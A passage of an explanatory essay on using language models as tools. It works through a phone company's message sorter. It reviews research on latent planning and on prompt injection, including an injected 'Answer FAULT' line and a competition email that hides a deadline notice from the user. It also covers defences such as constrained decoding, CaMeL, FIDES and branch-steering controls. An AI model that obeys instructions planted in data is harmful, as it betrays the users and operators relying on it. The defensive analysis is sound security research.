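Differences between models explain why the line break matters in some studies and not in others. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme strongly from that position only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui found the same for Gemma3 27B and didn't test Gemma2 9B. *Planning or Improvisation?*, a stress test from September 2026, looked for the Claude result in open models and found that the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any of its comparisons. It also warns that the usual search for features finds those that write a rhyming word, so the search could miss a plan stored in another form.

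Steering the model's state at the last word of the first line can't by itself establish that the model has chosen its ending in advance. The second line has to rhyme with this word, so changing its state from "fright" to "fear" is much like editing the prompt. A model would respond to that change even if it used the rhyme only at the end of the second line, by looking back at the first. Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. Maar and colleagues count it as forward planning because an early representation determines a later word, while Ma and Rui say of the same behaviour that most models "condition" on the rhyme word throughout.

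The disagreement about backward planning must come at least partly from differences in the tests, because both groups tested Qwen3 models. Maar and colleagues test whether a line leads to its own rhyme more often than chance would predict. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a steered line makes the new rhyme more likely than an unsteered line does, and they keep steering while they measure. That steering might outweigh any effect of the line's words. Their rules for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, so the steering may not have fully removed the original rhyme.

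Both sets of results are consistent with models preparing the last few words of a line. In some Qwen3 couplets, a feature for "night" was active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced the whole phrase, though only a few outputs were both coherent and adapted to the word. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads (units that each do part of the attention step), which usually matter only towards the end of the line. There is much weaker evidence that open models compose a whole line around its final word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do.

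Planning of the "accountant" kind looks more general. Maar and colleagues steered models at the question mark towards answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", and in all 23 models the article ("a" or "an") changed to fit the new noun. But different parts of the network handled articles and rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and suggest that models learn to plan one common task at a time. So finding planning in one task is weak evidence that the same model plans in another.

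### How far ahead the information reaches

Articles and rhymes are easy to study because they have predictable places in a sentence, but we can learn little about ordinary text from them. As a check, Ma and Rui trained probes on general text. The probes became steadily less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

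The distance depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on artificial tasks and compressed their activations into a limited set of codes. They then measured how much one code reveals about another, using mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

*A* summarises the model's computation on the prompt, and *B* is the state from which it produces a later token. If the two are independent, their mutual information is zero. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information after ten tokens was about a fifth of its value for the next token.

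It stayed high when the models had to find a route through a network of numbered points. On short routes, the activations held more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first. The team compares this to working backwards from the goal, as a person might. Many of these puzzles had two correct routes and one decoy. When a conventionally trained model solved a short puzzle of this kind, its activations held 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it didn't take as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio was only 1.45.

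These are correlations, so they have the same weakness as probes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The models were also trained only on these puzzles, and a model trained to find routes will presumably look further ahead than one trained to continue web pages.

A plan can also change while the model is writing. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, describe this with Bayes' rule. If *I* is the prompt and *s* a complete response, then

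P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s).

P(s) stands for the model's general tendencies, and P(I | s) for how well a response fits the prompt. A prompt written by a person differs from model-written text, and the paper argues that this difference makes the model less certain and gives its general tendencies more weight at first. As the model writes more, the prompt should regain its influence.

Yan and colleagues tested the idea on two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In one experiment, the models wrote lists of 60 guesses at people's heights, and their activations predicted the number eight tokens later more accurately as the list went on. By the end, the activations explained nearly 80% of the variation for one model and almost all of it for the other. Yan and colleagues interpreted this as planning that grows stronger. But the models used greedy decoding, and if their lists settled into a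 repeating pattern, the pattern alone could make later numbers predictable, as in 0, 2, 4, 6.

In the other experiment, the models continued a list of random numbers drawn around a fixed average. When the true average was 0, Llama's first number averaged −9.6, and later ones moved back towards 0. When given a list it had produced itself, it started at −2.7. This fits the theory, but the results across all settings are mixed. Starting from its own numbers brought Llama significantly closer to the true average in three of seven settings and took it significantly further away in two. For Qwen, the difference wasn't significant in any setting.

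If Yan and colleagues are right, a one-word answer comes at the point where the model's general tendencies affect its output most, and there is no later text to correct it. They tested only lists of numbers, so it is too early to expect the same bias in the sorter's labels.

### Internal signals that a tool is needed

Activations can also contain information about whether the model is likely to fail. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on arithmetic, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures. Some tasks were easy to answer directly, while others were nearly impossible without a calculator, a search or another function. The researchers first made each model answer without tools and marked a task as needing one if the model failed. They then trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model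 had written anything.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. Within each level of difficulty it was still between 0.83 and 0.96, so the probe was not just telling easy tasks from hard ones. The models' behaviour followed the signal poorly. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Asking for written reasoning first could lower accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it wrote about calling a tool without producing a valid call.

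Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose the opening of each response, which was either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a sentence saying that a tool was needed. Across the six models, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

The experiment supports the claim that outside software can extract a useful prediction of failure from the models' activations. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title, that the models already "know" when to call a tool. The experiment changes the text at the start of the response but not the activations that hold the signal, so it can't show that the model itself uses the signal. The signal also describes how hard the question is for the model and needn't represent any later word, so it doesn't meet the conditions for latent planning.

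Someone who runs their own model could still use a probe in a module that has no functions to call. A probe trained on past mistakes might flag messages that the sorter is likely to mislabel, which can't be identified from the label BILLING alone. The probe may not work as well on labels as on arithmetic, so it would need to be tested on them.

### From a planned word to a goal in the world

The causal evidence for planning is limited to words, rhymes and sentence forms, usually a few tokens ahead and at most a line of verse ahead. A module that writes English has to do some planning of this kind to put "an" before "accountant". If the requirement that a tool do no planning of its own applied to planning words, it would exclude almost any model that writes grammatical sentences. The planning a designer has reason to worry about is aimed at something outside the text.

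Larger models may plan more than the ones tested here. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies the correct next word even after a wrong prediction. A model that wrongly predicts "a" never has to finish the sentence from there. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, so a bad choice can make the rest of that output worse. Many current commercial models have had a lot of this training, and nobody has run comparable open tests on them.

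Showing that a model has a goal in the world would take much more evidence than showing that it plans a noun. Suppose someone claims that the sorter avoids the label FAULT in order to reduce the number of free engineer visits. Researchers would need to find a representation of that outcome and show that changing that representation changes the labels. They would also need to rule out a mere habit of avoiding the word FAULT, which they could do by telling the model that BILLING now triggers the visit. A sorter that was trying to prevent visits should start avoiding BILLING instead, and should adapt in the same way to new messages and label names. Behavioural tests of goal-directedness check for this kind of flexibility without examining the model's activations.

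Showing that the sorter has a lasting goal would take further evidence, because it keeps no memory between calls. The same goal would have to arise again from the weights or the prompt each time a message came in. Such a goal would also be harder to find inside the model, since an aim such as fewer visits has no single output token to trace back from. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and finding the direction in the activations that corresponds to it. They note that there has been little work on this so far.

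## Instructions in the data, and what a fixed output format can limit

The sorter keeps no goal between calls, but a customer's message can introduce one. Suppose a customer has heard that a FAULT label brings a free visit from an engineer, and adds "Answer FAULT" to a complaint about a bill. If the sorter outputs FAULT because of those words, that is prompt injection, in which a model treats text as an instruction when it was only meant to process it as data.

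### One stream of tokens

The company's instructions and the customer's message reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, so developers put special markers around each part and train the model to prioritize the company's text. But the markers are tokens too, and the model follows them because of a learned tendency that some wording can override.

Customers often write sentences like "please cancel my contract" or "tell your colleague to ring after six", and the sorter needs them to find the right queue, so deleting everything that looks like an instruction wouldn't work. The sorter should treat these sentences as evidence about what the customer wants, not as orders to itself. A sentence such as "this is a fault, not a billing matter" is partly evidence and partly an order.

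An injected order is a more direct attempt to change a verdict than the notices about retraining and shutdown in the experiment on judges, which didn't specify an answer. Injected orders also make batching riskier, because one customer's sentence in a prompt with 25 messages could change the labels of the other 24.

The attacker can be someone other than the user. If an assistant reads someone's email, anyone who can send that person an email can try to give the assistant orders. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and most recent measurements concern it.

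### How often models obey

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

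About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate as people made more attempts, so a low rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts.

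The competition was easier for attackers than real life usually is. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. Attackers also had to hide the attack, which made their task harder, but that requirement wouldn't protect a sorter, because a one-word label wouldn't reveal the attack anyway.

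The 13 models date from 2025, and there is some evidence that newer ones resist attacks better. When the team reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The differences between models probably depend more on the developer's training than on general ability, since scores on a set of hard science questions had only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with resistance.

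### What training changes

Training a model to ignore embedded instructions can make it ignore useful ones too. Software documentation, for example, may contain a formatting rule that a coding assistant should follow. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, trained two small open models to distinguish legitimate instructions from harmful ones. Their method, EDIC, rewards a model for each legitimate instruction it follows and penalises it for each harmful one it follows, so a model can't score well by obeying everything or nothing.

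| Model | Training | Harmful instructions rejected | Legitimate instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none added | 67.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | SecAlign | 81.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | ReasAlign | 83.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | EDIC | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none added | 74.9% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 91.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ReasAlign | 93.1% | 87.3% |
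| Llama-3.1-8B | EDIC | 92.8% | 91.7% |

SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign made the models safer but less useful. ReasAlign improved both rates in the paper's own figures, although the paper presents this trade-off as a general fault of earlier methods. The comparison also favours EDIC, because the test items come from the same process that produced its training data. On CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark, EDIC still cut successful attacks from 54.3% to 15.8% for Qwen and from 28.6% to 2.5% for Llama.

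The sorter never needs to obey anything in a customer's message, so training it not to follow any embedded instruction would suit it, provided it still uses requests as evidence of how to sort the message. Even in the best result in the table, about one in fourteen harmful instructions were not rejected.

Changing the prompt alone helps less. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that handle email, travel, banking and chat. Marking off the untrusted text or repeating the user's instruction after it reduced GPT-OSS's hijacking rate from 48% to between 27% and 42%, depending on the method. For Qwen3-30B, a reminder reduced the rate from 49% to 36%.

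Dehghantanha (2026) concludes in *SoK* that operators must assume a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. On that assumption, the code around the model has to limit what the model can do, starting with the code that picks its tokens.

### Constrained decoding, one step at a time

The sorter's prompt specifies three allowed labels, but the model may write something else. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every next token that would break the required format.

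The designer first writes a grammar, a formal description of the permitted outputs. For the sorter, the grammar allows BILLING, FAULT or OTHER, followed by the stop token. Before each token, the software works out which tokens in the vocabulary could continue the text so far without breaking the grammar. The result is a mask, with mᵢ = 1 for an allowed token and mᵢ = 0 for a blocked one. The forward pass produces the probabilities pᵢ as usual, and the software then computes

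qᵢ = mᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼpⱼ.

Blocked tokens get a probability of zero. Dividing by the sum makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again.

Suppose each label is a single token and the model is reading the message about the double charge and the dead box.

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| BILLING | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| FAULT | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| OTHER | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Any other text | 0.55 | 0 |

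The three labels had a combined probability of 0.45, so masking the other tokens raises BILLING's probability from 0.30 to 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. BILLING is still three times as likely as FAULT, because the mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens. Greedy decoding picks BILLING. The grammar then allows only the stop token, and the output is complete.

The mask ensures that the output is a valid label, even if the model gives valid labels very little probability. A customer's message can't make the sorter return a web link, a command or a copy of its instructions, but it can still make the sorter return FAULT, because FAULT is on the list. The mask is applied after the forward pass, so it doesn't change any reasoning the model does before its first token.

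The mask also discards information. In the example, the model gave more than half the probability to text that wasn't a label. It might have been about to write that the message reports two problems and that it's unclear which matters more. After masking, the numbers look the same as if the model had given all its probability to the three labels, split 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

A mask can hide a refusal in the same way. Without a mask, a sorter that refuses to label a customer's threat might return an apology, which the code would reject as an invalid label. The mask forces the sorter to return a valid label instead, so nothing prompts the code to send the message to a person.

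The designer could add a fourth label, UNCLEAR, for messages the sorter can't classify. The formula would still divide the probability of an apology among all the allowed tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, rather than giving it all to UNCLEAR, so the prompt has to explain the new label well enough for the model to use it. The software can also record the allowed tokens' total probability before masking, here 0.45, and send messages with a low total to a person.

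Labels of more than one token cause a subtler problem, because the mask works one token at a time. Suppose the company adds the label NO REPLY for messages that need no answer. For some message, the model gives 0.4 to "OTHER" and 0.6 to "NO", mostly as the start of "NO LABEL FITS". After "NO", it gives "REPLY" a probability of only 0.1. Without the mask, OTHER would have a probability of 0.4 and NO REPLY only 0.06. With the mask, greedy decoding picks "NO" because it is a valid beginning, and the grammar then forces "REPLY", so the output is the far less likely label. Single-token labels avoid this.

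### What a strict format does to accuracy

A strict format can raise or lower accuracy, depending on what goes wrong without it. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-397B lost accuracy in some tests because they strayed from the format. Constrained decoding would have kept Llama to valid tool calls and Qwen to short answers in those tests, but it couldn't have made their answers correct.

A strict format does harm when it leaves no room for steps the model needs to write down, such as those of a long calculation. The harm comes from what the grammar leaves out, not from the masking itself. A grammar can make room by requiring a sentence about what the customer wants before the label. The sentence has to come first to influence the label. The code should read only the label and treat the sentence as untrusted, since an injected instruction could shape its wording.

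A label-only format probably limits the sorter only slightly, because its task is short. The company can check by running the same sample of messages with and without the written sentence.

### Limiting effects instead of thought

A designer can also accept that an attacker may control the module completely and make sure that this does little damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The rule limits the effects of a hijacked module however much the module reasons or plans. It thus enforces the requirement that a tool have no control over what happens next, whether or not the module also meets the requirement that it not reason.

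The simplest of the paper's six designs resembles the sorter. The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and doesn't see the results, much like a "switch" statement in a conventional program. Another design suits collections of documents. If an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate model call reads each file and returns only yes or no. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly classed as an invoice, which gains its author nothing beyond what sending a real invoice would.

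Some tasks need more output than a yes or a label. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a design in which a privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary code stores it under a name such as $VAR$. The privileged model can then pass $VAR$ to the email function without seeing the address.

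CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and others (2025), takes this further by having the planning model write a complete program before anything reads the data. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss", the program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries, and emails the result to an address fixed in advance. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't change the recipient or add a second email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the changed text can still do harm if the boss believes it.

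Code can also keep a record of where each value came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels every value as trusted or untrusted. A value made from several others is labeled untrusted if any of them is. The code then checks each proposed action against these labels. For example, it might let the system send a message only if untrusted text influenced neither the decision to send it nor the choice of recipient. The message itself may still contain untrusted text, such as text from a web page.

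Restricting an answer's format limits the influence untrusted text can have on later steps. FIDES can query a quarantined model about whether an email requests a meeting and use constrained decoding to force a yes or a no. The planner receives the answer but not the email, so the attacker controls at most one bit. A choice among three labels carries about 1.6 bits, and free text has no such limit. But the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions about one document can together carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages.

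### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With the rules switched on, the researchers counted none, but they excluded attacks that only changed the wording of a text. The tested version didn't use constrained decoding, which most of the tasks didn't need, so the result is evidence for the labels and rules rather than for the restricted answers. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

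| Type of task | No defence | Rules only | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

"Rules only" means that the model reads everything itself, so most later actions break the rules. Hiding untrusted values from the planner recovers part of the loss, except in travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES. Some of the losses are intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

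The rules don't make the planner's decisions sensible either. In one task, the assistant had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the transaction's untrusted subject line. The rules allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced it.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider such comparisons partly unfair. An isolated assistant has to finish without help, while the score of an undefended one assumes that a person would approve everything it does. In practice, companies often don't let an undefended assistant act alone. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, asks the user to approve every tool call that does more than read. The team therefore measures

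TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks).

Earlier papers compared TCR@0 for the isolated system with unlimited approvals for the undefended one. Kolluri and colleagues also built an assistant on top of FIDES that takes the rules into account when planning. It completed up to 9% more tasks without approval and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It saves some approvals by asking the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If a harmless email contains ten things to do, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. The protection then depends on how carefully the user reads the email.

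Isolation limits the assistant more when it operates a computer through its screen, because the planner can't see what is on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program in advance to cover whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The paper's headline figure is that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of the 109 tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 57% in at least one of five attempts and 28% in a single attempt.

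Cruder restrictions can make an assistant even less useful. *CounterSteer* also reports on a tool filter, which switches off functions that a task doesn't seem to need. None of 176 attacks succeeded against it, but the assistant's task completion fell to 10.9% of its normal level.

### A wrong label still picks a branch

Fixing a program in advance prevents an attacker from adding steps, but not from influencing which steps run. If the program includes the rule "if there is a cookie notice, click on it", anyone who can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice can choose where the assistant clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker doesn't need to give any instructions, because the quarantined model's output is false and the program responds to it as its designer intended.

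*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tests these attacks on a benchmark of 101 tasks, from bank transfers to changes in a patient's dose. Separating the planning model from the reading model gave almost no protection on its own. On the cases that ordinary agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% of the time against one with separate models.

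In their own system, COBRA, the planning model also lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use, and it does this before the assistant sees any untrusted content. If the task needs a critical value that no trusted source can supply, such as an account number, COBRA asks the user. Ordinary code then checks each request as it leaves the computer, because you can't tell from a click on the screen whether it will open a tab or confirm a payment. The permissions expire when the program moves to another branch.

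No attack in the benchmark succeeded against COBRA. This is partly due to the scoring, which counts an attack as successful only if an action breaks the limits in force at that point, and COBRA is designed to enforce those limits. Steering the assistant into a permitted branch with permitted values wouldn't count as a success. COBRA also completed 97% as many tasks as the system with separate models, but this figure doesn't include what that system had already lost through isolation.

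*INFUSE* (2026) found much less benefit from outside controls in assistants that use a computer's command line. It tested a simplified version of CaMeL's rules and Progent, a system that limits which tool calls an assistant may make. Neither reduced successful attacks by a clearly measurable amount, and Progent cut task completion by 64–75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. Only extra training of the model itself, with Meta-SecAlign, gave a measurable improvement. These results apply to the adapted versions, not to CaMeL as its designers built it. A likely difficulty is that a single command can do too many things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant with permission only to find and move files could still find confidential ones and move them to a public folder.

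The sorter's labels can trigger a much narrower range of actions. A customer who tricks it into answering FAULT gets a message into the fault queue, which they could also have done by claiming that the line was dead. The trick becomes more valuable if a FAULT label books an engineer automatically. In that case, the company can have its code test the line first and book an engineer only if the test finds a fault.

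## Using the model to write the tool instead of being the tool

If the telephone company's code tests the line before it books an engineer, a wrong label does less harm, but a language model still runs on every message. The company could instead use a model once, to write an ordinary program, and then run only the program. Server load and neighbouring messages would then no longer affect the labels.

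### From examples to a frozen program

Suppose the company wants to catch mistyped account numbers. A formula computes the last digit of each number from the other digits, but the engineer who chose the formula has left and nobody wrote it down. The company has several hundred numbers that its billing system has marked valid or invalid. It could proceed in five steps.

1. Specification: a programmer writes down what the program receives, what it returns and what it should do with odd inputs, such as a number with spaces in it.
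2. Candidates: the programmer gives a language model the specification and some of the examples, and asks for several programs.
3. Selection: ordinary code runs each candidate in a sandbox, an environment without access to the network or other files. It discards programs that crash and keeps the one with the fewest errors on examples that the model hasn't seen.
4. Freezing: a person reads the chosen program, tests it on a third set of examples, and stores it with the versions of the language and libraries that it needs.
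5. Versioning: every later change gets a new version number and has to pass the old tests, and the log records which version checked each number.

The third set of examples is necessary because the best of several candidates may have scored well partly by luck. If the frozen program gets all 300 fresh examples right, its error rate is probably below 1%, since a program with a higher error rate would get them all right less than 5% of the time.

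### Programs against direct answers

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested the second and third steps in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on a set of examples. Their method, LLM-PV, which first appeared in October 2025, gives a model 100 labelled examples, prompts it for up to five Python programs, and picks the program with the fewest errors on another 100 examples. The model gets no feedback from the second set.

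Each of the 13 tasks is a yes-or-no question, usually about a string of 100 digits or bits. For comparison, the team put all 200 examples in a prompt and asked GPT-5 to label new inputs directly. The team ran both methods with and without tools that let the model run code while it worked. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy on some of the tasks; guessing would score about 50%. The last row gives simple averages of the published scores across all 13 tasks.

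| Question | Direct answer, no tools | Direct answer, tools | Program, no tools | Program, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones odd? | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Is it odd in ten unknown positions? | 47% | 79% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Does the string contain 10101010? | 41% | 51% | 64.7% | 100% |
| Is it a palindrome? | 79% | 91% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Do the brackets balance? | 57% | 59% | 79.9% | 100% |
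| Is the number prime? | 55% | 62% | 52.9% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 47% | 56% | 64.0% | 80.6% |
| Is the SHA-256 hash odd or even? | 44% | 46% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Mean of all 13 tasks | 54.9% | 65.7% | 61.0% | 94.4% |

With tools, GPT-5 wrote programs that scored 100% on 10 of the 13 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8. Without tools, writing a program was only slightly better on average than answering directly, and on palindromes it was much worse. The large gain came from combining program writing with tools, because the model could test its ideas on the examples before it settled on a program. For two kinds of task, programs learned from strings of 10 symbols also worked on strings of 100.

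LLM-PV works only if the model proposes the right rule. In a logged run on prime numbers, GPT-5 began with rules about digits and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method that must have been in its training data. When 47 was added to each number, which makes the rule less familiar, accuracy fell to 80.6%. Every method scored close to chance on a task that used a SHA-256 hash, even though the program that computes the answer is short. The hash scrambles its input so thoroughly that the examples give no clue to the rule.

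### The frozen program and the four requirements

A frozen program can meet all four requirements, but someone has to check that it does. It is repeatable if it uses no random numbers, clock or outside data. The Miller–Rabin test usually uses random numbers, so a program that includes it needs a fixed seed or a fixed list of numbers to try. Separability is easier to arrange, because a function that receives one account number and stores nothing between calls can't be influenced by other customers' numbers.

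Whether a generated program meets the requirement to do no reasoning is less clear, because it could search through possibilities as a chess program does. But a person can still read the steps it follows, which is usually what a designer wants from a non-reasoning module.

A tool must not control what happens next, and this takes more care to ensure for a generated program than for the sorter. The sorter returns a word, while a generated program could delete a file or send a request if its environment allowed it. The frozen version should therefore run in a sandbox too. In *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?*, Coelho, Li and Tee (2025), who work at the security company Zscaler, list security holes and unpredictable behaviour among the risks of letting a model write arbitrary code. They propose that the model combine predefined functions and logical rules instead. This is safer, but it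 limits the model to what someone has already built.

### Errors that end up in the code

One objection is that this method only moves the model's errors from running the tool to writing it. Anything that can change a model's verdict, such as the order of the examples or an irrelevant remark, can also change the program it writes. A remark that faults entitle customers to a free visit might lead the model to write a stricter rule for faults, which the program would apply to everyone. An attacker could hide an instruction in an example message to make the model add a condition that favours anyone who uses a certain phrase.

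Held-out examples reveal an error only if at least one of them triggers it. If a faulty branch affects one input in 1,000, 100 examples have about a 10% chance of including such an input.

Frozen code can be tested and read. A tester can easily run a million inputs through it, including inputs meant to break it. A reviewer can spot a strange condition that no test has triggered, which nobody can do by reading a language model's weights. It also doesn't matter whether the model would write the same program again, since the company keeps the one it checked. This answers the objection well for a program of 20 lines, but much less well for one of 20,000, because few reviewers would notice one odd condition among thousands.

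### Why the sorter is hard to compile

A first program for the sorter might look for "charged", "bill" or "refund" and return BILLING if it finds any of them. If not, it looks for "dead", "broken" or "not working" and returns FAULT if it finds any of those. Otherwise it returns OTHER. This rule is repeatable and separable, and anyone can read it in a minute.

Then a customer writes, "I was charged for a line that never worked." The company wants this under FAULT because the repair team has to confirm the line was dead before anyone pays a refund. The rule finds "charged" and returns BILLING. The programmer can add "never worked" to the fault words and check those first. But then "You fixed my broken line and charged me twice for the visit" goes to FAULT, although the line is working again and the complaint is about money.

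Every fix adds a phrase or an exception, but customers keep finding new ways to say the same thing. "Nothing but silence since the day you installed it" contains none of the words on the list. To sort it correctly, a program would need to include the fact that a telephone line is supposed to carry sound. A language model has learned many facts like this, but they are spread over billions of weights, and nobody knows how to turn them into a short program.

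A standard result in learning theory, which Singhal and colleagues use, shows why length matters. Suppose a program of L symbols, drawn from an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, computes the rule exactly. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortest program that fits *m* examples has an error rate on new inputs of at most

(L ln |Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)) / m.

For a program of 200 characters, an alphabet of 128 and a δ of 5%, lowering this limit to 5% takes about 20,000 examples. A program a thousand times as long needs about a thousand times as many. The formula is pessimistic, since LLM-PV often found the exact rule with 200 examples. But LLM-PV depends on the model proposing the right program within a few attempts, which Singhal and colleagues expect to become less likely as programs get longer.

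None of the paper's 13 tasks depends on the meaning of open text. The test closest to untidy data used five tables, on subjects such as income and diabetes. LLM-PV scored between 71% and 92% on these, roughly level with standard learning methods but far below its perfect scores on palindromes and primes.

### A small trained classifier

A trained classifier can handle more varied wording than a list of keywords can. To build one, the company would have people or a large model label a few thousand messages once. An embedding model, a small network that turns text into a list of numbers, would then give messages with similar meanings similar numbers. Training fits a simple formula that converts those numbers into a score for each label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

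The classifier can return only the three labels. It has no prompt, so a customer's "Answer FAULT" doesn't compete with any company instructions, though those words may still raise the score for FAULT. With fixed weights and one message at a time, it is separable and, except when rounding decides a near-tie, repeatable. However, nobody can read its rule as they could read the keywords.

*100x Cost & Latency Reduction* (2026) uses small models of this kind to replace LLM calls in Google's databases BigQuery and AlloyDB. The small model learns from the LLM's labels, so it also learns the LLM's mistakes. If the LLM breaks the company's rule by filing complaints about router rental under BILLING, the small model will learn to do the same. A person can correct the labels before training, and only has to do so once. Each labelling prompt should also contain only one message.

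### Model operators with a statistical guarantee

Another option is to keep using language models but limit how often a cheap model's answers may differ from an expensive one's. *Semantic Operators* (2024) describes LOTUS, a system for searching tables with conditions in ordinary language, such as "the message reports a fault". Each operation has a reference procedure called the gold algorithm. For a filter, a strong model checks every row in a separate call, because models often do worse with long prompts.

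Running the gold algorithm on every row is expensive, so a small model first gives each row a score. The system accepts rows with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to the strong model. It sets the two thresholds by having the strong model label a sample. The shortcut is acceptable if

P(accuracy ≥ γ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where γ is the target the user chose, δ is the permitted chance of missing it, and accuracy means agreement with the gold algorithm.

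The reliability of such a promise depends on the statistics behind it. LOTUS builds on an earlier method, SUPG, whose guarantee strictly holds only as the sample grows without limit. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) tested SUPG on a dataset altered to expose this weakness. SUPG missed its target in more than 75% of runs when the allowed failure rate was 10%. The paper's own method, BARGAIN, has a guarantee that holds for samples of any size. On four collections of text, with a target of 90% agreement, one version of BARGAIN avoided 11% to 59% of the calls to GPT-4o by using GPT-4o-mini instead.

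*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026), from the data company Snowflake, tests a method that sets targets for both precision (the share of accepted rows that belong) and recall (the share of rows that belong and are accepted). The method is guaranteed to meet each target at least 80% of the time. In 14,450 runs on five datasets, it met both targets in 89.4% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset. The strong model had to label 4.7% to 54.6% of the rows. The method handles only yes-or-no questions, so BARGAIN's accuracy guarantee would suit the sorter's three labels better.

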